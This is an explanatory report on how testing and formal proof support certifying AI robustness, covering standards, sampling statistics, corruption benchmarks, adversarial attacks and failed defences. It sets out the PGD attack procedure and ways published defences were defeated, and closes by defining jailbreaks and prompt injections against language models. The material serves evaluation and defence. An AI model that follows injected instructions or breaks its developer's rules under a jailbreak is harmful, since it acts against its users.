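# Testing and Formal Proof as Evidence for Certifying the Robustness of AI Systems

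## What it means to certify that an AI system is robust

Robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. Regulators, manufacturers and customers want evidence of robustness before a system reads a medical scan or helps to steer a car. A certifier, the person or body that judges this evidence, can use two broad kinds. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a defined set.

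The results can differ widely for a traffic-sign classifier, a program that takes a picture of a road sign and returns a label such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) examines three compact neural networks that sort German signs into 43 classes. The best network labelled 96.45% of the German test pictures correctly. A certifier can use this figure to answer one question, how often the system fails.

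A different question is whether the system can fail at all within given limits. Postovan and Erașcu picked three test pictures for each network and set five limits on how far every pixel value could move (1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps on a scale from 0 to 255). They submitted the resulting 45 problems to the 2023 edition of an annual competition for verification tools, which allowed eight minutes for each. No tool proved that the label was safe for any of them. The tool with the most answers, α,β-CROWN, reported an alteration that changed the label in 39 of the 45, although the organisers penalised three of its results as wrong or unsupported. Even without those three, the 96.45% network must have failed at least six of its 15 problems, because the other two networks account for only 30. These results show that such failures exist, but nine pictures are far too few to show how common they are.

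### Robustness and its neighbours

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 24029-1, *Assessment of the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), defines robustness as an AI system's ability to keep performing as well as before "under any circumstances". A note extends the definition beyond changed inputs to events such as hardware failure. CEN-CENELEC published a European edition, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023*, in 2023.

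No system literally meets the standard of "any circumstances", since a camera cannot read signs with paint over its lens. The phrase is usable only with an operating domain, which is the set of conditions and inputs for which the makers intend the system. ISO/IEC (2023), the standard 24029-2 on formal methods, gives the example of a face-capture system whose domain includes a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels. ISO/IEC (2025), the draft of 24029-3 on statistical methods, counts behaviour both inside and outside the domain as robustness. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, background noise is a difficulty inside the domain and Austrian German is one outside it. Similarly, the network that scored 96.45% on German road signs scored 88.17% on Belgian and 81.50% on Chinese ones, even though Postovan and Erașcu had removed the signs with no German counterpart.

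Robustness is a separate property from accuracy, safety and security, which ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 lists beside it. Accuracy is how often a system is right under ordinary conditions, and robustness is how well it maintains that accuracy when conditions change. One can rise while the other falls. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks that classify small photographs. One network classified 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 66.04%, meaning that a tool proved for that share of the images that the label was correct and would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 of full scale to each pixel. A wider version of the network had higher accuracy (85.37%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28%). Part of that drop may be due to the tool's 1,000-second time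 limit, which it reached on 1,433 images for the wider network and 658 for the narrower one.

Safety concerns harm and depends on the whole vehicle. A car can be safe despite a fragile classifier if it slows down whenever a reading is in doubt, or unsafe despite a perfectly steady one if its brakes fail. Security concerns hostile people and includes matters such as data theft that have little to do with steady answers. It overlaps with robustness when someone deliberately alters an input so that the system gets it wrong, which is called an adversarial example. Whether resistance to such inputs counts as robustness or security is partly a matter of convention. The draft of 24029-3 treats it as robustness. The EU AI Act, as quoted in the robustness guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), names robustness and cybersecurity separately and mentions adversarial examples under cybersecurity.

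### Stating the requirement exactly

Let *f* stand for the model and *x* for an input, here the picture of a sign as a list of numbers. Let *δ* stand for a perturbation, which is any change to the input, whether it comes from fog, a dirty lens or an attacker. Let *ε* be the largest size of change under consideration. The basic requirement is then:

for every *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*,  *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*)

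In words, no change of size *ε* or less alters the answer. The double bars stand for a measure of size, which differs between papers. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses straight-line distance. Postovan and Erașcu use the largest change to any single pixel value. The same *ε* can therefore describe very different sets of pictures. For example, a colour image of 30 by 30 pixels consists of 2,700 numbers. Changing each number by 3 steps gives a change of size 3 by the largest-pixel measure and about 156 by straight-line distance.

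The requirement is only that the label stay the same, whether or not it is correct. A program that labelled every picture "stop" would satisfy it for any *ε*, so a robustness figure means little without an accuracy figure.

A specification states the requirement in full, as a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. In one of Postovan and Erașcu's problems, each of the picture's 2,700 numbers has a lower and an upper bound. If the original value is 24 and *ε* is 10, the bounds are 14 and 34. The final clause describes failure, where one of the other 42 classes scores at least as high as the correct one. A verification tool searches for an input that meets all these conditions. Any such input is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists shows that the label stays correct for every input within the bounds.

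A proof is useful because there are too many possible pictures to test them all. Even with *ε* at 1, each whole-number pixel value can go down by 1, stay the same or go up by 1, so there are up to 3 to the power of 2,700 possible pictures around a single original, a number with 1,289 digits.

### Local and global robustness

A local robustness requirement covers the inputs close to one given input. In an example from ISO/IEC 24029-2, a network that correctly labels an image as a car must also give that label to every version of the image rotated by up to 5 degrees. The size of the perturbation is measured here as an angle. A bound on pixel values would be a poor substitute, because rotating an image shifts its edges, and single pixels can change from black to white while the object stays recognisable.

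Global robustness means that the property holds over the whole permitted range of inputs. Every picture in the operating domain, not just the one car, would have to keep its label under a turn of up to 5 degrees. A local guarantee for one picture does not carry over to the next. Global robustness is closer to what people want to know. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that network designers typically have little interest in the neighbourhood of a single input and would ideally understand all the relevant ones.

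A global guarantee cannot cover every possible input because, as Tobler and colleagues put it, "no useful classifier can be robust everywhere". A series of blends can lead from a picture of a stop sign to one of a speed-limit sign in steps smaller than *ε*. If no step of that size may change the label, every picture in the series must have the same label, including the two signs. A global requirement on a classifier therefore has to exclude the ambiguous blends from its domain.

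Doing so is hard for images, because nobody can write down which lists of 2,700 numbers are pictures of road signs. It is easier where each input has a meaning of its own. Ladner and colleagues describe aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, and control tasks with two to six dimensions in which a safety property has to hold everywhere in the bounded state space. For images, "global" sometimes means only a long list of local checks. Postovan and Erașcu at one point describe it as the local check applied to every picture in the test set, and they left even that aside because it would enormously increase the size of the problem. A certifier who sees the word "global" therefore has to find out which sense the writer intends.

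### Verification and validation

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 takes two definitions from older software standards. Verification is confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements. Validation is confirmation that it fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. If the specification requires a sign classifier to keep its label under every change of 3 pixel steps, a classifier that does so passes verification. Validation includes checking whether that specification is relevant to rain, stickers and faded paint on German roads.

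Usage elsewhere varies. AESIA repeats the ISO definitions and adds that verification comes before validation and does not require running the program on real data. Neural network researchers, including Postovan and Erașcu, generally use "verification" to mean a proof that a trained model has some property. ISO/IEC itself contrasts "testing" with "validation" approaches in one passage of TR 24029-1, where "validation" seems to cover the mathematical methods. Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" to mean the samples they use to compare candidate models. The term "formal verification" avoids most of this confusion. It means a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies a specification for every input the specification covers.

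### Three families of methods

ISO/IEC sorts the methods for assessing robustness into statistical, empirical and formal ones.

| Family | Source of the evidence | Example for a traffic-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Performance measured on data sets, with reproducible figures | How far does accuracy drop on foggy pictures? |
| Empirical | Experiments, observation and expert judgement, including field trials | Does the car read signs satisfactorily on a test route? |
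| Formal | Mathematical proof over a set of inputs | Does the label survive every change of up to 3 pixel steps? |

Statistical and empirical methods both rest on observation. ISO/IEC separates them because empirical work can involve subjective assessment, so a second team may not get the same result. The road experiment in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) is empirical. The researchers drove production cars past manipulated signs on a sunny afternoon, ten times per scenario, and in 97% of runs the car displayed the sign that the attackers intended. This is good evidence about those cars and signs in that weather, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary driving, where few signs have been manipulated.

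Testing covers the statistical and empirical families, and proof covers the formal one. A test supports a claim about the cases tested. It supports a claim about a wider population, such as all daytime encounters with German signs, only if those cases are a fair sample of that population, and then with a margin of error. A proof supports a claim about every case in a set, including those nobody will ever try, but not about anything outside the set.

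Estimating how often a system fails therefore requires a sample, since a proof about nine pictures doesn't give a failure rate for the road. One failed test is enough to show that a system can fail, but when the set of inputs is too large to test in full, only a proof can show that it can't. ISO/IEC acknowledges that tests are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to give guarantees, and that the mathematical methods usually need approximations to handle so many dimensions. It treats each family of methods as a source of partial indicators and expects evaluators to combine them.

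### What a certificate covers

The word "certificate" has a technical and an institutional meaning. In the technical literature, a computer program certifies a system's outputs. Tobler and colleagues call an output "certified robust" if it has passed a mathematical check that no perturbation within the bound could change it, and the "certified accuracy" of the competition networks uses the word in the same sense. In industry and law, a certificate is a document in which an organisation attests that a product meets stated requirements. In aviation, a public authority issues it, and Collins Aerospace, which contributed problems to the verification competition, cites the need for this approval as a reason to use rigorous methods. In other sectors, an independent inspection body may issue the document, or the manufacturer may make a declaration on its own responsibility. AESIA's guide, which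 is not legally binding, also lists ethical-use licences and a private foundation's seal as aids to certifying robustness. A computed certificate can be part of the evidence for an institutional one, but somebody still has to judge whether the proof concerns the right property.

Both kinds of certificate mean something only if they name a property, a domain and a version of the system. For the sign classifier, the property might be that the label stays the same under any change of up to 3 steps per pixel. The domain might be each of 1,000 listed daylight pictures of German signs, and the version might be release 2.1 on a particular processor. The draft of 24029-3 would require organisations to document the intended domain and, where the method needs it, the expected behaviour under perturbation.

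The version matters because routine engineering changes can invalidate a robustness result. Manufacturers often reduce a network's numerical precision to fit a car's hardware, and ISO/IEC warns in the draft that this can affect robustness. AESIA recommends that providers update the documentation after each relevant change to the model, each retraining and each change in the operating context.

The certificate also has to state where the system begins and ends, since a classifier is only one part of the equipment a car uses to read signs. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), existing academic attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of commercial systems, but their overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign they have detected at a given place, so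 a brief misreading does less damage. Assessing the classifier alone would have made those cars look more fragile than they were. The 97% result in the later road experiment shows that the surrounding equipment doesn't offer dependable protection either, so certifying the car requires examining the camera, classifier and memory together.

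## What testing on samples can establish

Suppose a certifier wants evidence that a sign classifier misreads fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the signs a car encounters. The certifier draws signs at random from ordinary driving, runs the classifier on each and finds no mistakes. Whether this supports the claim depends on the number of signs tested, because a worse classifier can also pass a short test by luck.

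### From clean trials to a failure rate

Let *p* be the probability that the system fails on a single trial, and *n* the number of trials. If the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next, the probability of seeing no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The certifier chooses a small number *α*, the highest acceptable chance of passing a system whose failure rate is *p* or worse. The test must therefore satisfy (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *α*. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

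*n* ≥ ln(*α*) / ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.001 and *α* = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so 2,995 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. At this confidence level, the number of trials needed is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small.

The 95% describes the test procedure. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would pass at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular classifier is good enough need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

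A single failure weakens the claim considerably. The certifier now has to find the failure rate at which a result this good, with one failure or none, would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

With one failure in 2,995 trials, the certifier can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.6 in 1,000. Supporting the original claim of a rate below 1 in 1,000 with one failure allowed takes about 4,740 trials, and the certifier has to choose that plan before testing starts. If the certifier instead plans for 2,995 trials with no failures and extends the test to 4,740 after seeing one, a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

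The test also often rejects systems that meet the claim. A classifier that fails once in 2,000 trials has half the failure rate the claim allows, yet it gets through 2,995 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. One that fails once in 10,000 trials gets through 74% of the time. In practice, a manufacturer needs either a system that fails much less often than the limit or a much longer test.

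### Failures too rare to count

The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate being claimed. Claiming a failure rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and claiming a rate below 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion. If each trial is an hour of operation, 3 billion trials add up to roughly 342,000 years.

Aviation sets very low limits on the probability of failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the example of a flight system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. A system at that limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1,141,550 years with one copy under test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure would give only a very rough estimate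 of the rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit would take about three times as long, even if no copy failed.

One way to shorten the testing is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. For one program, the trend reached the required rate after the removal of 23 bugs, but finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Another way is to test faster than real time. This works for a system that handles one input a day if each test takes a tenth of a second, since the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so tests of that length save no time. An image classifier can process stored pictures quickly, but someone still has to collect billions of independent pictures and label each one correctly.

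Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. If the observer starts with no opinion, the probability that a system will survive another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000, and it would need a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of surviving a billion more.

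Less testing is enough only for someone who was already confident. Littlewood and Strigini find that a developer's record does little to justify such confidence. If ten out of ten earlier projects met their targets, the same kind of calculation gives the next one a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, of doing so. They don't regard the one-in-a-billion requirement as absurd, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But they argue that nobody can demonstrate it for complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

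The target for road vehicles is less extreme, but testing still cannot confirm it before a product launch. The RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its baseline. By the zero-failure formula, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

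### When the assumptions fail

All these figures assume independent trials, samples drawn from real use, a reliable judge of the output and an unchanged system. The trial count alone isn't enough to check any of these assumptions.

A car's camera takes many pictures of each sign it passes. These pictures are not independent trials, because they share the sign's dirt, angle and light, and a classifier will tend to get them all right or all wrong. Suppose the 2,995 test pictures show only 100 different signs, with about 30 pictures of each. In the extreme case, where the pictures of a sign are always all right or all wrong, the certifier has only 100 independent trials. Those support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100, instead of below 1 in 1,000.

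Test data must also be independent of the training data. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a pneumonia detector whose developers divided 112,120 chest X-rays at random between training and validation. Because the X-rays came from only 30,805 patients, many patients had X-rays in both groups, and the model could score well by memorising features of individual people. Its performance dropped when the developers divided the data by patient.

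The same paper gives an example of samples that don't match real use. A system looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% are red. If it is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one, a random sample shows 80% accuracy. That figure is correct for this factory but doesn't apply to one that paints most of its parts red. Schweighofer and colleagues also report audits of systems intended for all of Europe that developers had tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

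A judge of the output can miss mistakes or report false ones. If human labellers notice only half of the classifier's mistakes, 2,995 trials with no reported mistakes support an error rate below 2 in 1,000 rather than below 1 in 1,000. If the labellers wrongly report a mistake once in 1,000 pictures, even a perfect classifier has only a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 trials. Tests that check only whether the answer stays the same after a harmless change need no labels, but a program that calls every sign "stop" would pass them.

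Finally, test results are evidence only about the version of the system that was tested. Suppose a developer finds a fault at trial 2,000, repairs it and completes the remaining 995 trials without another failure. Only those 995 trials concern the repaired version, and they support an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini argue against counting the earlier trials too, because a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault might be. A change in the system's surroundings, such as a new design of road sign, can also make old test results less relevant, even if the software stays the same.

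### Simulated fog, noise and dirt

Random samples from ordinary driving contain few pictures taken in thick fog or through a scratched lens, so researchers often add such disturbances to ordinary test pictures by computer. The best-known collection of pictures made this way is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, at five levels of severity to a standard set of photographs. Although image classifiers had become far more accurate in the preceding years, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that corruption still caused about as many extra errors as before. The newer networks did better on corrupted pictures mainly because they did better on all pictures.

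Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of test to German traffic signs in *Robustness testing of AI systems*. They trained two networks, one with 99.0% accuracy on ordinary test pictures and one with 97.4%. For each disturbance they set a range, such as every rotation up to a certain angle, and counted a picture as robust only if the network labelled it correctly under every change they tried in that range. They left out pictures that the network misread before any change.

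Both networks scored at least 93.9% for random noise, rotation and uniform changes in brightness. They scored much lower when some parts of the picture became brighter and others darker, as happens with reflections and shade, and very low for stickers on the sign. When every pixel could change independently by a small amount, about half the pictures were robust for the less accurate network and almost none were for the more accurate one.

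Combined disturbances also produced failures that the separate tests had missed. One score was 94.7% for shifting the sign within the picture and 93.0% for changing its size, but 85.5% for both together. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated and the combination added no others, the score would be about 88%. The remaining gap must come from pictures that pass each test separately but fail the combined one. Testing every pair of disturbances is feasible, but the number of combinations grows quickly with three or more.

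None of these scores measures how often the system would fail on the road. A picture that fails at one angle out of many counts as a complete failure, no matter how often that angle occurs. Artificial fog may also differ from real fog in ways that matter to a network. One mistake Schweighofer and colleagues found in audits was that developers had simulated operating conditions with image filters and never tested the real ones. Simulated disturbances are most useful for finding weaknesses, and a certifier who wants a failure rate still needs samples from actual use. Tests with them also provide little evidence about attacks, because attackers search for the worst change instead of drawing one at random.

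### The TÜV Austria audit catalogue

TÜV Austria, an inspection and certification company, has been developing a catalogue for auditing AI systems with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019. As Schweighofer and colleagues describe it, the core of the catalogue is a statistical test, though it also covers software security, ethics and data privacy. The applicant must define the application domain, set minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and show that the system meets them on independent samples from that domain. The definition must include the sampling procedure, so that a third party can repeat the test.

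In one worked example, a classifier must be more than 90% accurate, and it labels 94% of the test samples correctly. With 100 samples it doesn't pass, because a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% would get at least 94% right 11.7% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. With 200 samples and the same 94% score, that probability falls to 3.2% and the classifier passes.

Audits usually test many requirements, which gives a system more chances to pass one by luck. If a system falls just short of each of 20 requirements and the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance of wrongly passing at least one at the 5% level. One remedy the paper describes is to divide the 5% among the tests. With 20 tests, each is run at the 0.25% level, which raises the number of clean trials needed to support a claim of "below 1 failure in 1,000" from 2,995 to 5,989.

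For robustness, the applicant also has to define abnormal situations and sample data from each one, to test whether the system recognises inputs it wasn't built for. The catalogue sets strict rules for testing a claim, but how strong the claim has to be depends on the individual case. The strictness of the statistical test depends on how much remaining risk the developers are willing to accept.

### "Bounding the Black Box" and its numbers

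*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer then estimates the failure probability with two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, and the system passes if an upper bound on the estimate is within the authority's limit. The methods do not need access to the network's internals. They cover random disturbances, such as lens scratches, but not deliberate attacks.

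Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed the first method for a single picture. It works as follows:

1. Generate many random variations of the picture, typically 1,000, within the permitted range.
2. Run the network on each one and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these confidence values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and check again. If that fails too, stop without a result.
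4. Use the bell curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong label would exceed a chosen threshold, such as 60%.

In one example, confidence in the wrong label averaged 49.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. The 60% threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, which gives a robustness score of 95.91%, meaning that about 4% of random variations would lead to a confident mistake. Across the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the average probability of such a mistake ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats.

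RoMA depends on the values being normally distributed. Fewer than 13% of the CIFAR-10 pictures met this condition before the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA produced a result for 90.48% of the pictures in the comparison of classes and for 82% of the runs in an experiment that varied the size of the disturbance. The remaining pictures have no score, and they may be less robust than the others.

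Passing the check is also only weak evidence that the bell curve gives the right probability for failures too rare to appear in the sample, which is the reason for using it. A failure probability of one in a billion corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the average, but the largest of 1,000 normally distributed values typically lies only a little over three standard deviations above it. The certificate would therefore rely on the curve's shape well beyond the values the check examined.

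gRoMA extends the method from one picture to a whole class. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, averaged the RoMA scores of up to 100 pictures per class, for a network with 93.7% accuracy, and obtained between 99.52% for cats and ships and 99.91% for aeroplanes. These scores leave out pictures that the network misreads without any disturbance. The aeroplane pictures all showed a single model, the Airbus A320-200, so that score may not hold for aeroplanes in general.

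The error margin on these averages was 5 percentage points. For aeroplanes, the estimated failure probability is 0.09%, but the upper bound is about 5.1%. This bound also depends on an assumption about the range of the scores. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a sample average differs from the true average by more than a given amount when the values lie within a known range. If the scores can lie anywhere from 0 to 100%, the probability that an average from 100 pictures is more than 5 points too high could be up to 61%. The published probabilities, all below 0.16%, assume a narrower range that the researchers derived from the spread of the observed scores, again using the normal distribution.

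Some independent evidence supports RoMA at moderate failure rates. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares it with an exact method that divides the input space into smaller and smaller regions until each is wholly safe or wholly unsafe. On networks small enough for the exact method, the results differed by no more than 1%. RoMA also took under 16 minutes on aircraft collision-avoidance problems that the exact method couldn't finish in 24 hours. Levy and Perl cite another comparison, on spelling errors in text, where the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values even though the data failed the normality check.

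This accuracy is useful for comparing classes or models, but Levy and Perl's case study requires much more. It concerns an automatic emergency braking system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per hour of operation, a figure they take from aviation. An error of one percentage point is ten million times as large. If the developer used Hoeffding's inequality without narrowing the range, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures. The case study describes the procedure and reports no measurements from a braking system. Littlewood and Strigini also note that the one-in-a-billion requirement for civil aircraft excluded software faults, which weakens the comparison with aviation.

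Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normality assumption can fail and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They also propose setting the acceptable risk publicly before testing. This doesn't depend on RoMA, and an authority could combine it with the zero-failure formula for more modest targets. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the classifier's input as part of its normal operation, gives guarantees from samples without assuming normality.

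### The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3

Work on ISO/IEC 24029-3, the draft standard on statistical methods, began in August 2023, and voting on it closed on 28 April 2026. ISO/IEC still lists it as under development, so its requirements may change.

The draft describes several ways to measure robustness. An organisation can compare performance under normal and abnormal conditions, or apply a specific disturbance and count the failures. It can also estimate the probability of a rare failure by sampling more heavily from the risky parts of the input space. Two other techniques, based on the geometry of the data and of the network's outputs, are suitable only for comparing networks. ISO/IEC states that methods for estimating the probability of failure are not sound, meaning that their results can indicate that a system is robust when it isn't. Their advantage is that they can explore the whole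 input space and find counterexamples.

Several of the draft's requirements address the weaknesses of sampling. The test data must represent the intended domain, and organisations must document how they obtained it. They must test meaningful combinations of disturbances as well as single ones, which would have revealed the drop to 85.5% in the traffic-sign study. During operation, they must regularly collect new data and repeat the assessment. They must also set and justify a pass threshold before testing, although the draft doesn't prescribe values.

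Under the pass rule for tests with a specific disturbance, a system counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. The rule sets no minimum number of trials and allows no margin for sampling error. If the rule is taken literally, a system would meet a threshold of 1 in 1,000 after ten trials without a failure, although at 95% confidence those trials show only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

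## What testing by deliberate attack can establish

Random samples provide little evidence about attacks, because an attacker looks for the worst permitted change to a picture. In a simplified case, suppose that moving any one of the 2,700 numbers in a 30-by-30-pixel colour picture by a small step raises or lowers the score of the correct label by the same amount, *a*. If the direction of each step is random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about √2,700 × *a*, or 52*a*. An attacker who knows the harmful direction for every number can make every step lower the score, for a total fall of 2,700*a*. Both changes are the same size by the largest-pixel measure, but the attacker's moves the score about 52 times as far. Random sampling would practically never find the attacker's change, because it is only one of 2 to the power of 2,700 combinations of directions.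 Real networks are less regular, but a classifier can still pass thousands of tests with random noise and fail against an attacker.

### How a search finds an adversarial example

For a neural network, an attacker can calculate the harmful directions. The calculation uses a number called the loss, which is high when the network does badly on the correct label. The gradient of the loss is a list that gives, for every pixel value, how quickly the loss would rise if that value increased. The most popular search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses it as follows:

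1. Start from the original picture or from a random point within the permitted range.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than *ε* from the original, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat until the label changes or the budget runs out.

Each round computes *x*ₖ₊₁ = *P*(*x*ₖ + *η* · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₖ))), where *L* is the loss, *η* is the step size and *P* is the correction in step 4. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used between 100 and 10,000 rounds in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

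If the label changes, the attacker has a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on the altered picture. This disproves local robustness for the original picture, however many other tests the network has passed. If the label doesn't change, there may be no adversarial example, or the search may have missed one. The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current picture, so the search can get stuck in one place while a failure exists elsewhere.

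Researchers usually report accuracy under attack, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which the attack finds no adversarial example. This figure is an upper limit on the true share with none, because a better attack may find more adversarial examples. A proof gives a lower limit. Both limits are available for a network that classifies handwritten digits, which Croce and Hein tested in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). Its designers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein's attacks reduced this to 93.96%, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%. The true figure therefore lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, and the original figure was at least 2.4 percentage points too high.

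### Defences that failed against better attacks

Most of the overestimates were larger. Athalye and colleagues examined nine techniques from papers accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper argued that its technique would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the techniques made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples. Some rounded the pixel values, so that a small step had no measurable effect. Others added randomness, or passed the picture through so many calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. Athalye and colleagues replaced the useless gradients with approximations, averaged over the randomness or reformulated the calculation. They defeated six of the seven techniques completely and the other partly.

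Croce and Hein then built AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks with fixed settings. A network fails on a picture if any of the four succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth makes random changes without using the gradient. Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 networks from recent papers. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the designers had reported, and for the other it was only 0.03 percentage points higher. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks, and more than 30 for eight of those. Nine further tests on defences that use randomness all gave lower accuracy than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

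| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as reported | Under a better attack | Who ran the better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser coding of pixel values, plus training on adversarial examples | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Cleaning the picture with a second network | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| A 2019 network for small photographs | 66.9% | 26.9% | Croce and Hein |
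| A 2019 network for handwritten digits | 64.3% | 0% | Croce and Hein |
| Training on adversarial examples alone | 47.0% | 44.0% | Croce and Hein |

Better attacks also changed the ranking. A buyer comparing the reported figures would have preferred the 2019 network for small photographs (66.9%) to the one that relied only on training with adversarial examples (47.0%), but AutoAttack reversed their order.

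Testing with a single attack can greatly overstate a network's robustness. One network kept 79.67% accuracy against the first of the four attacks but only 40.22% against all of them together. The network was so confident in its answers that the computer rounded the gradient to zero, which left the attack with no direction to follow. Dividing the network's internal scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made such an attack work much better. In the most extreme case, a network had 89.48% accuracy under one attack and 0% under another.

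### The RobustBench leaderboard

AutoAttack's results grew into RobustBench, a public leaderboard set up because more than 3,000 papers had left it unclear which defences work. Its best-known table covers CIFAR-10 photographs in which each pixel value can change by up to 8/255 of full scale, too little for people to notice. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in this table, none published after 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a 94-layer network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first and one by Wang and colleagues as fifth.

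*Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, contains an earlier copy of the table, in which the network by Wang and colleagues has 70.69% accuracy under attack. The current leader should have at least that. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison, with 59.53%, had already fallen to 32nd place in the earlier copy. Defences have therefore improved by more than 11 points on a common test, although the network in fifth place still fails on about three pictures in ten.

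RobustBench restricts the kinds of model it admits because a standard attack, such as AutoAttack, gives accurate estimates of robustness only for some designs. It also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular model, partly to discourage designers from tuning their defences to AutoAttack.

### Attacks on language models

For an image classifier, the permitted changes to an image are exactly defined, and a gradient search takes little compute. Language models are harder to test because an attacker can write any text, and small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. Two common attacks are jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user's interests.

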